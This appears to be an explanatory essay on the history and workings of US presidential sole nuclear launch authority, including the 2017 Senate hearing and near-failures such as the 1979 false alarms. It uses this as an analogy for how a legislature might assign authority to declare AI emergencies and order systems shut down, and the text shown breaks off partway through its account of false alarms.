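# Sole presidential nuclear launch authority as an analogy for concentrated AI emergency authority

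## What is sole launch authority, and why does one person hold it?

Sole authority is the rule that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and that no other official has to agree. The United States has followed it since the late 1940s. It covers a stockpile of nearly four thousand weapons and every kind of use, from a response to incoming missiles to the first use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war.

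Lawmakers are debating who should have the power to declare an artificial intelligence (AI) system an emergency and order it slowed or shut down. One option is to give that power to a single official, and the best-known example of a government doing this is the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Whether it is a good precedent depends on why one person got the nuclear decision and whether any of those reasons apply to an AI system that has gone wrong.

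The AI power involves two separate acts. An AI emergency finding is an official determination that an AI system poses or has caused a danger that justifies extraordinary powers. An emergency order is the command that follows, such as an order to restrict, suspend or shut down the system. Because the finding is a judgment about facts and the order is a choice about what to do, the order can be a bad one even when the finding is correct. A legislature could assign the two acts to different people and allow a different amount of time for each. The nuclear system already has a similar division, in which officers at warning centers judge whether missiles are coming and the president decides whether to fire.

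### From warning to launch

Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, divides nuclear decisions into those where the military wakes up the president and those where the president wakes up the military. The operating documents are secret, so most public knowledge of how either kind works comes from handbooks, retired officers and reporters. Knight-Boyle reconstructed the procedure in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, with help from General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces), and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official.

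If another country launches missiles, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost instantly, and ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command in Omaha, the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado Springs, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams in Omaha and Colorado Springs then give their commanders a confidence assessment, a judgment of how likely the attack is to be real, which is the nuclear counterpart of a finding. Ground radars can check the warning by a different physical method, but they detect intercontinental missiles only about ten minutes after launch, and a president may decide before then. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that confidence can be very high but almost never absolute, and the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War.

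If the assessment looks serious, duty officers open a conference call and add people in ascending order of rank. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip the ranks and bring in the president immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary and senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join the president on the line to describe the attack and explain the options. Any of these advisers might be out of reach. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal decision conference run by the senior duty officer at the Pentagon command center.

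The president picks from the "black book", a list of preplanned strikes kept in the "football", the briefcase that a military aide carries near him at all times. A former aide to Bill Clinton likened the list to a Denny's breakfast menu. If missiles are incoming, the president may also wait for them to land before choosing. He may also ask Strategic Command for a strike that isn't on the list, though in a crisis planners have time to improvise only small ones.

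Next the president proves who he is with a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit". The code only confirms his identity, though people often think it unlocks the weapons. The command center then turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. That step could take a single minute. Crews compare the authentication codes in the message with those on a sealed card in their own safe, and if the codes match, they launch. Land-based missiles could leave two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and none can be recalled after launch.

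Many people take part in a launch, but only the president decides whether to order one. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" and not the chain of command. The command center verifies the president's identity, and the crews verify that the message is genuine, but neither judges whether the strike is a good idea. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a primer on a history website, says many people wrongly believe the secretary of defense must also agree.

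A two-person rule applies at the bottom of the chain of command, where the two officers in each land-based missile crew must turn their keys together. Even this rule is looser than it sounds, because five crews control a squadron of fifty missiles and two crews' votes are enough to fire. The other three crews could refuse without preventing the launch.

Officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, which senators and witnesses discussed at a 2017 hearing. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The duty also has little effect below the top level. Knight-Boyle points out that crews in underground bunkers do not know why an order has come, so they have no basis for judging whether it is lawful.

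When the president orders a strike without a warning of attack, the order travels down the same chain, but no incoming attack limits the time to decide, and no official has to certify that an emergency exists. Kehler said that in his old job he would have wanted to know what was going on, and that whoever took the call should ask for more information rather than say no. He and Weaver both think it very unlikely that a president could start a war this way on an ordinary day. Weaver worries more about a president who is erratic during a war, when the legal case for a strike is easier to make and nuclear options are already under discussion.

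In *A Sobering Duty*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kos and Gibbons (2025) argue that the advisers' conference would necessarily come before any launch order, which they call a de facto requirement to consult. That seems right as a description of how the process works, but the president can listen to every objection the advisers raise and still order a launch.

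### How the president came to hold it

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote the July 1945 strike order that led to the bombing of Hiroshima, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it. Groves later described President Harry Truman's part as "one of noninterference". On August 10, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That day Truman exercised sole authority for the first time, to stop the atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that he had stopped it and that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan's offer of surrender had arrived that morning, which probably mattered as well.

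On paper, Truman at first needed Britain's concurrence to use the bomb. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two countries had promised not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952), an internal paper on how the president should get advice about atomic weapons, records that a new arrangement of January 1948 replaced the agreement and left out any promise about use. Prime Minister Clement Attlee came to Washington in 1950 to regain a commitment to consultation, but Truman would say only that he desired to keep him informed.

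The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and let the president transfer them to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". The Act did not specify who could order their use, but in practice the president controlled that decision because the military could not use the weapons until he transferred them. Weapons at that time had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. In July 1948, Truman told his defense secretary that he did not intend to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to use the bomb. A week later he told a meeting of officials that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because its use was to wipe out women, children and unarmed people.

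The written rule came that September, and its content was less certain beforehand than it looks now. In May, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall had asked which part of the government was supposed to authorize atomic weapons, and mentioned the Joint Chiefs of Staff acting on their own initiative as one possibility. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it. The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”* quotes a department official, Edmund Gullion, who thought the decision would have to lie with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs.

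Paragraph 13 of NSC-30, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, leaves the use of atomic weapons in war to be decided "by the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". Most of the paper argues that the government should not decide in advance whether or when it would use the bomb, partly because any public hesitation might tempt the Soviet Union. Leaving the choice to the president when the time came kept those questions open. In 1962, John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision: "History had given him this power."

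Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, loosened the arrangement through predelegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to act under stated conditions without a fresh order. In April 1956 he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 also let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. The authority still formally came from the president, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Russian attack "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not get through.

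Until 1968, standing orders called for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of those countries had attacked, or neither. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he did. Later presidents continued to withdraw advance authority, and the last formal grant, to the commander of North American air defense, seems to have ended in 1992. According to Kehler, this happened because officials gradually decided "the risks outweighed the benefits".

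### Civilian control, speed and deterrence

Defenders of sole authority give three reasons for it, and they did not arrive together.

Sole launch authority began as a way to keep nuclear weapons under civilian control. Truman feared that generals would treat the bomb as a bigger version of the weapons they already had, and he wanted an elected official to decide whether to use it. Speed is unlikely to have been his concern. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, planned on 40 to 45 days to get ready for war, and its commander said in 1948 that a single bomber might need up to five days to take off. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. In *The President and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) reaches the same conclusion from the debates of the period, which were originally about civilian versus military control rather than speed.

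Royall's request of May 1948 did mention sudden attack, and he wanted the authority made clear so that there would be "no delay in acting". But that only required settling in advance who held the authority, and the Joint Chiefs would have served that purpose as well as the president.

The argument from speed arose in the 1950s, with Soviet long-range bombers and then, from 1957, intercontinental missiles. It first moved authority away from the president. In 1956 Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a field commander whose radar shows enemy bombers about to attack him, and the answer was predelegation, which authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. If speed is all that matters, the power should go to whoever is closest to the radar. The government could return the decision to the president, a single distant civilian, only after it had built a system fast enough for him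 to use. In early 1962 Kennedy wanted to know what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room "to launch an immediate nuclear strike", according to Burr (2025), a National Security Archive historian of the nuclear briefcase known as the football. By November the White House had a folder of emergency procedures for the briefcase, and in 1963 the Joint Chiefs produced the first version of the black book.

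The president already had sole launch authority before the military spent years making it possible for him to use it quickly, so speed was not the original reason for giving it to one person. The modern argument for it rests on missile flight times. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Detection, conferencing and transmission would take up part of that time, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

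The third reason is deterrence. An adversary who believes that an attack will bring retaliation is less likely to attack, and each additional person who must approve the retaliation could prevent it. Participants in a discussion at CSIS worried that limits on the president's authority could delay a response and make the threat less credible to enemies and allies. The Air Force dismissed Major Harold Hering after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Wellerstein attributes the dismissal to the damage such questions would do to the credibility of the arrangement.

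Deterrence is a serious argument for sole authority, but it does not by itself justify limiting that authority to one person. It counts against giving anyone a veto, but not obviously against letting several people each order a launch. Predelegation probably made a surprise attack on Washington less attractive to Moscow. Civilian control and the fear of accidents are the reasons not to let more people order a launch, and civilian control only prevents generals from deciding alone. It does not exclude a second civilian. The case for exactly one person therefore depends on deterrence, civilian control and the fear of accidents together.

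### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners need weapons that always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise, a tension they call the always/never dilemma. Measures that help with one half tend to hurt the other. Predelegation and missiles on high alert make it harder for an enemy to prevent a response, but they add ways for a weapon to go off without a considered decision. The Kennedy administration began requiring coded locks, called permissive action links, inside the weapons themselves. These locks help prevent unauthorized use, but they can also stop a legitimate launch if the code does not arrive.

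Sole authority seems to satisfy both demands, provided "never" covers only launches without a proper order. If every proper order comes from one known person, crews can obey quickly once they have checked the codes, and they can treat everything else as unauthorized. But an order is proper if it comes from the president, so if he misreads a warning, panics, or wants the wrong thing, a system that launches on his order is working as its designers intended. Knight-Boyle credits the architects with making an accidental or unauthorized launch extremely unlikely, but finds that protection against a mistaken or unlawful presidential order depends on individuals being willing to obstruct it.

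### First use and launch under attack

First use means using nuclear weapons before an adversary does. Launch under attack means ordering retaliation after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land (some writers call this launch on warning). A president can order either on his own authority, but the ten-minute deadline applies only to launch under attack.

The deadline exists because an attack could destroy land-based missiles, which sit in silos at known locations, and the command system that carries the president's orders. Submarines at sea may well survive an attack on US territory, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president could choose to let the missiles land and respond afterwards. In *Loose cannons*, Bruce Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer, proposed making this the rule. He wanted to remove first use and launch on warning from the president's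 options and build a command system sturdy enough to retaliate after a strike, because in his view deterrence depends on that ability.

A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first would not face a comparable deadline. The decision would most likely follow a conventional war that was going badly or a crisis with another nuclear power, and these take days or weeks to develop. In 1952, the council's staff wrote that in a surprise attack the president would have to launch an immediate counter-attack and consult congressional leaders as soon as he could afterwards. In anything short of a surprise attack, he would "doubtless want to consult" them beforehand. The staff expected the need for a decision to follow a period of rising tension, with time for advice.

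The Congressional Research Service finds that critics and defenders of sole authority agree that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to seek anyone's approval. They disagree about less extreme cases, and several bills now before Congress therefore target first use. The arguments for leaving first use to the president alone concern deterrence rather than speed, chiefly that the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first and wants adversaries to stay unsure whether it would. The argument from speed applies to launch under attack, so anyone who uses it to justify a lone decision-maker for AI has to show that an AI emergency would leave similarly little time to decide.

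### Law, policy and custom

Little of this authority is set out in statute. Truman's White House announced in November 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorize the bomb, and the council's staff repeated the phrase in 1952, but no statute dealt with the question. *The President and the Bomb* calls the statement incorrect and suggests that it stretched the custody provisions of the 1946 Act. The usual legal argument today is that the authority is inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. That argument appeared later than the practice it defends, but it could still be good law, in which case Congress may have limited room to change the rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* noted in 2017 that the Congressional Research Service treated the question as unresolved. The firmer legal constraints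 are the law of armed conflict, which requires that a strike be necessary and proportionate and that it distinguish military targets from civilians, and the military code, which obliges officers to refuse unlawful orders.

Most of the rest is policy, set by directive, including NSC-30 and the procedure that Lay (1952) circulated to the departments in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*. Under that procedure, the president would authorize the secretary of defense to use the weapons, and military possession of them would carry no right to use them. The current version is a Defense Department instruction that the public cannot read, and the department reaffirmed the rule in a report to Congress in 2024. Presidents granted and later withdrew predelegation by their own decision. A president could presumably require a second signature for first use in the same way, and the next president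 could drop the requirement.

Consulting advisers is a custom, except that directives give the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a place in the process. Former officials mention consultation more than any other part of the system when they want to reassure people. A president who skipped the conference and called the command center directly would face hard questions from the officer who answered, but he would not have broken any law by failing to consult.

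## What did the Senate learn in its 2017 hearing?

On November 14, 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked three former officials what would stop a president from ordering a nuclear strike for no good reason. They said he would need many people's help and that officers must refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen after an officer objected, General Kehler said he did not know exactly. Another witness said the president could replace anyone who refused.

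### Why the committee met

In the months before the hearing, President Donald Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and spoken of having "no choice but to totally destroy" it. In the official transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), several senators tie the hearing to Trump. Ben Cardin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, said people at his town hall meetings kept asking whether the president could order a nuclear attack without any controls, and that as far as he could tell, the answer was yes. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said senators feared that Trump was "so unstable" that he might order a strike "wildly out of step" with national security interests. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman, instead described the hearing as one of a series on executive power, and said at the start that he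 would not support any change that weakened deterrence.

Corker also noted that neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had met on the subject since 1976. That year, after members had introduced several bills on first use, a House subcommittee under Clement Zablocki, a Wisconsin Democrat, held the hearings recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *First use of nuclear weapons* (1976). The background study for the hearings, the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), describes worries that a president could decide alone to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war that had begun lawfully, and that he might hand the decision to a subordinate.

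The researchers could not find out whether any president had delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. They asked the Pentagon, which replied that "only the President can authorize the use of our nuclear weapons" and that the details were secret. At the time, the commander of North American air defense probably still held predelegated authority. The Pentagon's reply was defensible because that authority came from the president, but Congress still did not know who could use the weapons.

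By 2017 senators on the committee were worried about the president himself and had little concern about subordinates. They worried more that he would start a war with a nuclear strike than that he would escalate an existing one.

### Who wakes whom

Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether Congress should have to authorize first use. Feaver replied by distinguishing between the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military. If officers wake the president with a warning of attack, he has very little time and decides alone. Feaver thought everyone on the panel believed the system would carry out his order. If the president wakes the officers, "maybe in an extreme funk", he needs the cooperation of a lot of people, and they will want to know why he is asking.

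An attack that may be about to start falls between these cases. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Kehler whether there was any process for deciding that an attack was imminent. Kehler distinguished tactical warning, in which sensors show an attack under way, from strategic warning, in which there is solid evidence that one is coming. Strategic warning leaves more time, but he conceded that it was "not precisely defined".

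Brian McKeon, the third witness, had been acting head of policy at the Pentagon under President Barack Obama and, before that, chief Democratic counsel to the same committee. He called imminence "very fact-specific" and admitted that this was "a bit of a lawyer's dodge". His clearest example of an imminent attack was several missiles on launchpads and good intelligence that the enemy meant to fire them at the United States rather than test them. Other cases fall on a continuum from there to preventive war, which means attacking a country because of what it might do later. Murphy asked whether merely possessing a nuclear missile that could reach the United States would count as an imminent attack. McKeon thought it would not. Feaver said most Americans would see a North Korean missile of that kind as a grave threat, but left the legal test to the lawyers.

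The definition matters because McKeon's account of the president's powers depends on it. He thought the president could act alone against an attack that was under way or imminent, but otherwise needed Congress's approval. No witness named anyone except the president who would decide which situation the country was in. Johnson suggested to Kehler that the president's authority is nearly absolute once he determines that an attack is almost upon the country. Kehler said yes, and added that context matters. The president therefore decides whether the limit on his own order applies. A law on AI emergencies would have the same weakness if the official who gives the emergency order also decides, without review, that the emergency exists.

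### The duty to refuse

Kehler told the senators that the military "does not blindly follow orders" and that a nuclear order has to meet the same legal tests as any other. Cardin asked whether, as head of Strategic Command, he would have disobeyed a presidential order for a first strike that he judged disproportionate. Kehler said yes, though he expected "a very difficult conversation" first.

Corker then asked about an unexpected order given without any discussion in the National Security Council. Kehler did not think the lack of discussion would make the order illegal. He would have had to work out whether it was legal, and in the meantime he would have said, "I have a question about this", and "I am not ready to proceed". Johnson asked, "And then what happens?" Kehler said that he did not know exactly, that these were hypothetical scenarios, and that at this point "the human factor" would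 take over.

Other answers showed how narrow the duty is. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether an officer must refuse only if no reasonable person could think the strike necessary and proportionate, or whether less doubt is enough. McKeon knew of no strict standard, and Kehler could not immediately describe one. Feaver said officers start by presuming that an order from the proper authority is legal.

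That presumption would be especially strong for a strike from the black book, because military lawyers review those plans in advance. Kehler called the plans a "playbook" whose legal questions the planners had already settled. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked in writing whether there would be any legal review if the president chose one of them. In answers that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the transcript, Kehler wrote that more discussion would be appropriate if the real situation was "completely different" from the one the planners had considered. Advance approval cannot settle whether a strike is proportionate, because that depends on what is happening that day, but a general who objects has to argue against a plan that his own lawyers once cleared.

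The duty also falls on very few people. Kehler recalled from his early years in a launch center that launch crews cannot judge whether an order is lawful. McKeon said the system was meant to leave that judgment to the defense secretary and the four-star generals.

There is also no record of how the duty to refuse an unlawful order works under pressure. Booker asked for cases from the previous fifty years in which American officers had refused such an order. Kehler knew of no case in which anyone had intentionally given them one, but he knew of many in which lawyers had raised and resolved problems before the order went out. Those cases may be evidence that early legal advice works, but the commanders in them wanted the advice.

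### If the president insists

Young asked what a president could do about a commander who refused. McKeon answered that the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to comply. If that failed, McKeon said, the president would have to replace either the secretary or the commander, and the country would by then be in a real constitutional crisis.

In the written answers, McKeon quoted the statute on the military chain of command, which runs from the president to the defense secretary and then to the relevant commander. The statute begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President". On its face, a president might not have to fire a person who objected, because he could direct the order around them. It is also unclear whether a refusal in Omaha would physically stop the launch message, since the Pentagon command center sends it to the crews.

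Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, did not believe that advisers would resist for long. He said the president had "pretty much" hired them all, and he expected them to be too alike to offer real opposition. But the Senate confirms the head of Strategic Command, and Kehler said the job goes to experienced officers rather than political allies. McKeon said that "four-star generals are not shrinking violets" and recalled a commander who foresaw an order he thought might be illegal, unrelated to nuclear weapons, and began questioning the Pentagon's lawyers months ahead.

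Four days after the hearing, General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's old job, told a security forum in Canada that officers would answer an illegal order by offering the president lawful alternatives (Reif, 2017, *Senate Examines Launch Authority*). This is probably the most realistic picture of what a refusal would look like. But the officers would still be helping the president find a lawful way to respond, which could be a nuclear strike.

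### Is cooperation a check?

Feaver told Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, that there was no button the president could lean on by accident. He said the president "can only give an authenticated order, which others would follow". It is reassuring that the president can only give an order, but not that others would follow it. Feaver counted the officers who wake the president and present his options as people cooperating with him. They do cooperate, but they help him decide and are in no position to stop him.

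A person acts as a check on a launch only if they have the right to refuse and their refusal can stop it. Most of the people a president needs for a launch only carry the briefcase or check codes, and they have no right to refuse. The few who could object with any authority are the head of Strategic Command, the defense secretary, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and lawyers who advise them. They can refuse only on the ground that the order is illegal, and the president can replace them or perhaps bypass them.

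Their involvement still has value because it takes time. A president who wants a strike in anger may change his mind after an hour of argument, and if he has misunderstood something, someone has a chance to correct him. Most of the witnesses' confidence rested on this delay, but it does little to stop a president who has made up his mind after careful thought.

It also does nothing to stop an order that is legal but foolish, which the military code obliges officers to carry out. Reif reported that such orders were the bigger concern for some of the senators, and the hearing did little to reassure them. Cardin had said he wanted to tell his constituents that the system prevents "an impulsive and irrational decision", but that he could not. After the witnesses' testimony, he might have been able to tell them that it prevents an impulsive decision, but not an irrational one.

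### Congress and the war power

McKeon thought the real limit on a president was not in the launch system but in the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. He argued that a fight with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would plainly be a war, and that a president had no authority to start one unless Congress authorized it first. He cited a 2011 Justice Department opinion on Libya, which said the need for approval depended on the "nature, scope, and duration" of the conflict. He also cited a letter from a Joint Staff admiral, who wrote that only a ground invasion could find and destroy all of North Korea's nuclear program.

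Feaver was less sure that the answer would be no in Korea. The Korean War ended in an armistice, and he suggested that the old United Nations resolutions, together with later ones on North Korea's weapons, might already give a president some legal basis to act. He stressed that he was not a lawyer. If he was right, the president's lawyers could use that basis to argue that acting was legal.

McKeon's limit has a larger gap, because it covers starting a war but not what the president does in a war that Congress has approved. This had troubled members of Congress in 1975. That year, the Congressional Research Service interpreted the president's power over operations in a lawful war as "virtually unlimited" unless Congress had restricted it. Under that reading, the president could use nuclear weapons in a war that Congress had approved expecting it to be conventional.

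### The case for leaving the law alone

All three witnesses nevertheless advised great caution about new legislation. Kehler's main reason was that nobody can foresee every scenario. A law that limits the president in certain cases has to describe those cases, and a mistake in the description could weaken deterrence in a crisis that lawmakers never imagined. He also worried that conflicting signals from Congress about whose orders count could lead to "confusion, or paralysis in the operating forces at a critical moment".

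Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, added that allies might build their own nuclear weapons if they came to doubt American promises. He also defended what he called calculated ambiguity. He argued that Saddam Hussein may have held back his chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War because he could not rule out an American nuclear response. All three witnesses agreed that this ambiguity was still useful.

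Feaver based his argument on the history of the system, in which well-meant changes at one level had repeatedly caused surprises at another. He described a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions from senior leaders give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds so they can still do their jobs. The leaders may never hear of these workarounds, so a rule that looks stricter on paper can leave them understanding less about what would really happen.

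McKeon said he had struggled to find a principled way to constrain the commander in chief within the executive branch. He thought changing the process out of distrust of one president would set a bad precedent for later ones. When Udall proposed requiring the vice president or another official to approve a first strike, McKeon was "not sure that is a wise course", and the other two witnesses broadly agreed. Reif reported that all three opposed the idea, which is fair, although Feaver had earlier listed certification by additional cabinet officials among the ideas worth considering.

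Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The deterrence arguments apply mainly to retaliation, and Feaver said that he and other academics were discussing proposals that would not change launch under attack. McKeon's worry about precedent has little force against a rule that binds every president. Kehler's point is harder to answer, because any exception for an attack needs a definition of an attack, and the witnesses had just shown how difficult that is. Feaver's paradox does not depend on nuclear deterrence, so it is also a warning against requiring another person's approval to use any emergency power.

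Feaver preferred to give the president more time. He suggested better missile defenses, and communications that could reach all the advisers in a crisis. He also thought a congressional review of the system would help reassure the public, even if Congress decided to change nothing.

James Risch, an Idaho Republican, said North Korean analysts would study every word of the hearing, and warned them that lawyers and talk of proportionality would play no part in the heat of battle because the president would decide quickly. This was awkward because the witnesses had spent much of the hearing assuring the American public that lawyers would be involved. The two claims are compatible only if Risch was talking about an attack in progress and the witnesses were talking about all other situations.

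### After the hearing

Corker closed by noting that McKeon and Kehler saw no need for legislation. Markey replied that the assurances would not satisfy the public, and that he did not think "we should be trusting the generals to be a check on the President". Four days after Trump's inauguration, he and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill to forbid the first use of nuclear weapons unless Congress had authorized it, and thirteen other senators had signed on. Two weeks after the hearing, IPS's commentary *First Use of Nuclear Weapons Would be Counterproductive* (2017) urged that the hearing be "just the start" of a process of change.

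Congress has not changed the rule, and bills to restrict first use are still pending. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a memorandum on whether such limits are constitutional, quotes the Markey and Lieu bill, which defines first use as a strike made "without the President determining that the enemy has first launched a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. Even under that bill, the president alone would determine whether the enemy had launched.

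## How has one-person control of nuclear weapons failed or nearly failed?

No president is publicly known to have ordered a nuclear launch by mistake or in a rage. The near failures fall into four kinds. A president may be impaired or impulsive and give an order he would later regret. A false alarm may leave him only minutes to judge it. The people who write his briefing and list of options may in effect choose for him. The only check on him may be what the officials around him are willing to improvise.

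### An impaired president

In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would send troops to help the Arab side. Around midnight, Blair and his crewmate, on duty in a missile bunker in Montana, received an emergency message to get ready to fire and took their launch keys out of the safe. Blair writes that President Richard Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence", and that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, the White House chief of staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered the alert without him. The alert was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Blair saw it himself but learned about Nixon's condition only later.

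If this account is right, Nixon's impairment led to his absence rather than a reckless order, and unelected officials took a step that made nuclear war more likely. Sole authority did not prevent this, because it covers the order to fire and not the many moves that bring forces closer to firing.

George Carver, a former CIA official, reportedly said that a drunken Nixon ordered a nuclear strike in April 1969, after North Korea shot down an American spy plane, and that Kissinger persuaded the Joint Chiefs to wait until morning. The story is secondhand and nobody has confirmed it, so it is weak evidence.

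A sober, healthy president can also overreact. A retired general told Blair that Jimmy Carter became angry at a limited Soviet strike during a nuclear exercise and ordered a massive counterattack that would have all but guaranteed the destruction of American cities. This too is one man's recollection, and Carter knew it was an exercise. But Carter was a former naval officer with a reputation for care, which suggests that choosing a steady president gives less protection than people hope. Donald Trump has also described the protection as personal, telling The New York Times in an interview quoted in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that one thing could constrain his power on the world stage: "My own morality. My own mind."

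### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have twice been worried enough about a president to take their own precautions. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with him or Kissinger before following any unusual order from Nixon, who was then fighting impeachment over Watergate. Most accounts date this to the summer of 1974, shortly before Nixon resigned.

The evidence for the instruction is thin. Press reports from that August and later recollections describe it, but no written order has come to light. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Blair wrote that the two secretaries "reportedly" gave the instruction, but in his 2020 essay he stated it as fact and placed it before the alert of October 1973. Nobody has shown that Nixon gave an order that would have triggered the instruction.

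Blair thought the step may have been prudent but called it "dubious in legal terms". Its legality depends largely on what the officers were supposed to do after they called. A defense secretary is normally in the chain of command, so he can ask to hear about a strange order at once. But he has no power to make a lawful presidential order wait for his permission, and a secretary of state is not in the chain at all. Schlesinger was probably within his rights if he only wanted officers to call him, but not if he wanted a veto.

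General Mark Milley's case is better documented, and the following account is not seriously disputed. On January 8, 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley. In a letter that day, she told her colleagues she had asked him how to stop "an unstable president" from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley testified that September that he had told her the president alone could order a launch but did not launch alone, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. After the call, he met officers to go over the launch procedures.

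Accounts differ on what Milley told the officers. In their 2021 book *Peril*, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report that he instructed them to take no launch order from anyone unless he was involved, and had each confirm that they understood. Milley testified that he was reminding them of the existing process and never tried to insert himself into the chain of command. The book also says that he promised to warn his Chinese counterpart if the United States was going to attack. Milley said that his calls to China were routine and coordinated with the defense secretary's office, but Christopher Miller, the acting secretary in January, denied authorizing any such promise.

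As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Milley could advise on a launch but commanded no forces. He acted lawfully in reminding officers that he had a part in the launch conference, but it would have been unlawful to tell them to hold a valid order until he joined the call, because the president has no duty to consult him. President Joe Biden pardoned Milley in January 2025, so a court is unlikely ever to rule on his conduct.

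In 2018, Blair noted that Schlesinger and Kissinger were civilians, and thought that the former generals then advising Trump lacked "any proclivity to conspire against the commander-in-chief". Three years later, General Milley, the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took a step that at least resembled Schlesinger's. Informal checks are hard to predict even for experts, and a president who knows what Milley did can choose a chairman who would not do the same.

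### False alarms under a deadline

The best evidence on false alarms comes from 1979 and 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a bipartisan Senate report, describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers hold a missile display conference when a sensor picks up something odd. If the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) thinks there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A missile attack conference adds the president.

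From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America. Four alarms in that period reached the threat assessment level. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

One of the four false alarms came on October 3, 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the incident made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

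#### November 9, 1979

Five weeks later, a simulated Soviet attack from a test program entered NORAD's live warning display, which automatically passed it to other command centers. The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for Carter. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command noticed that their direct feeds did not match. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected nothing either, though the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

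The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Foundation says eight minutes passed before NORAD gave its assessment. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The alarm reached the level just below Carter but not Carter himself.

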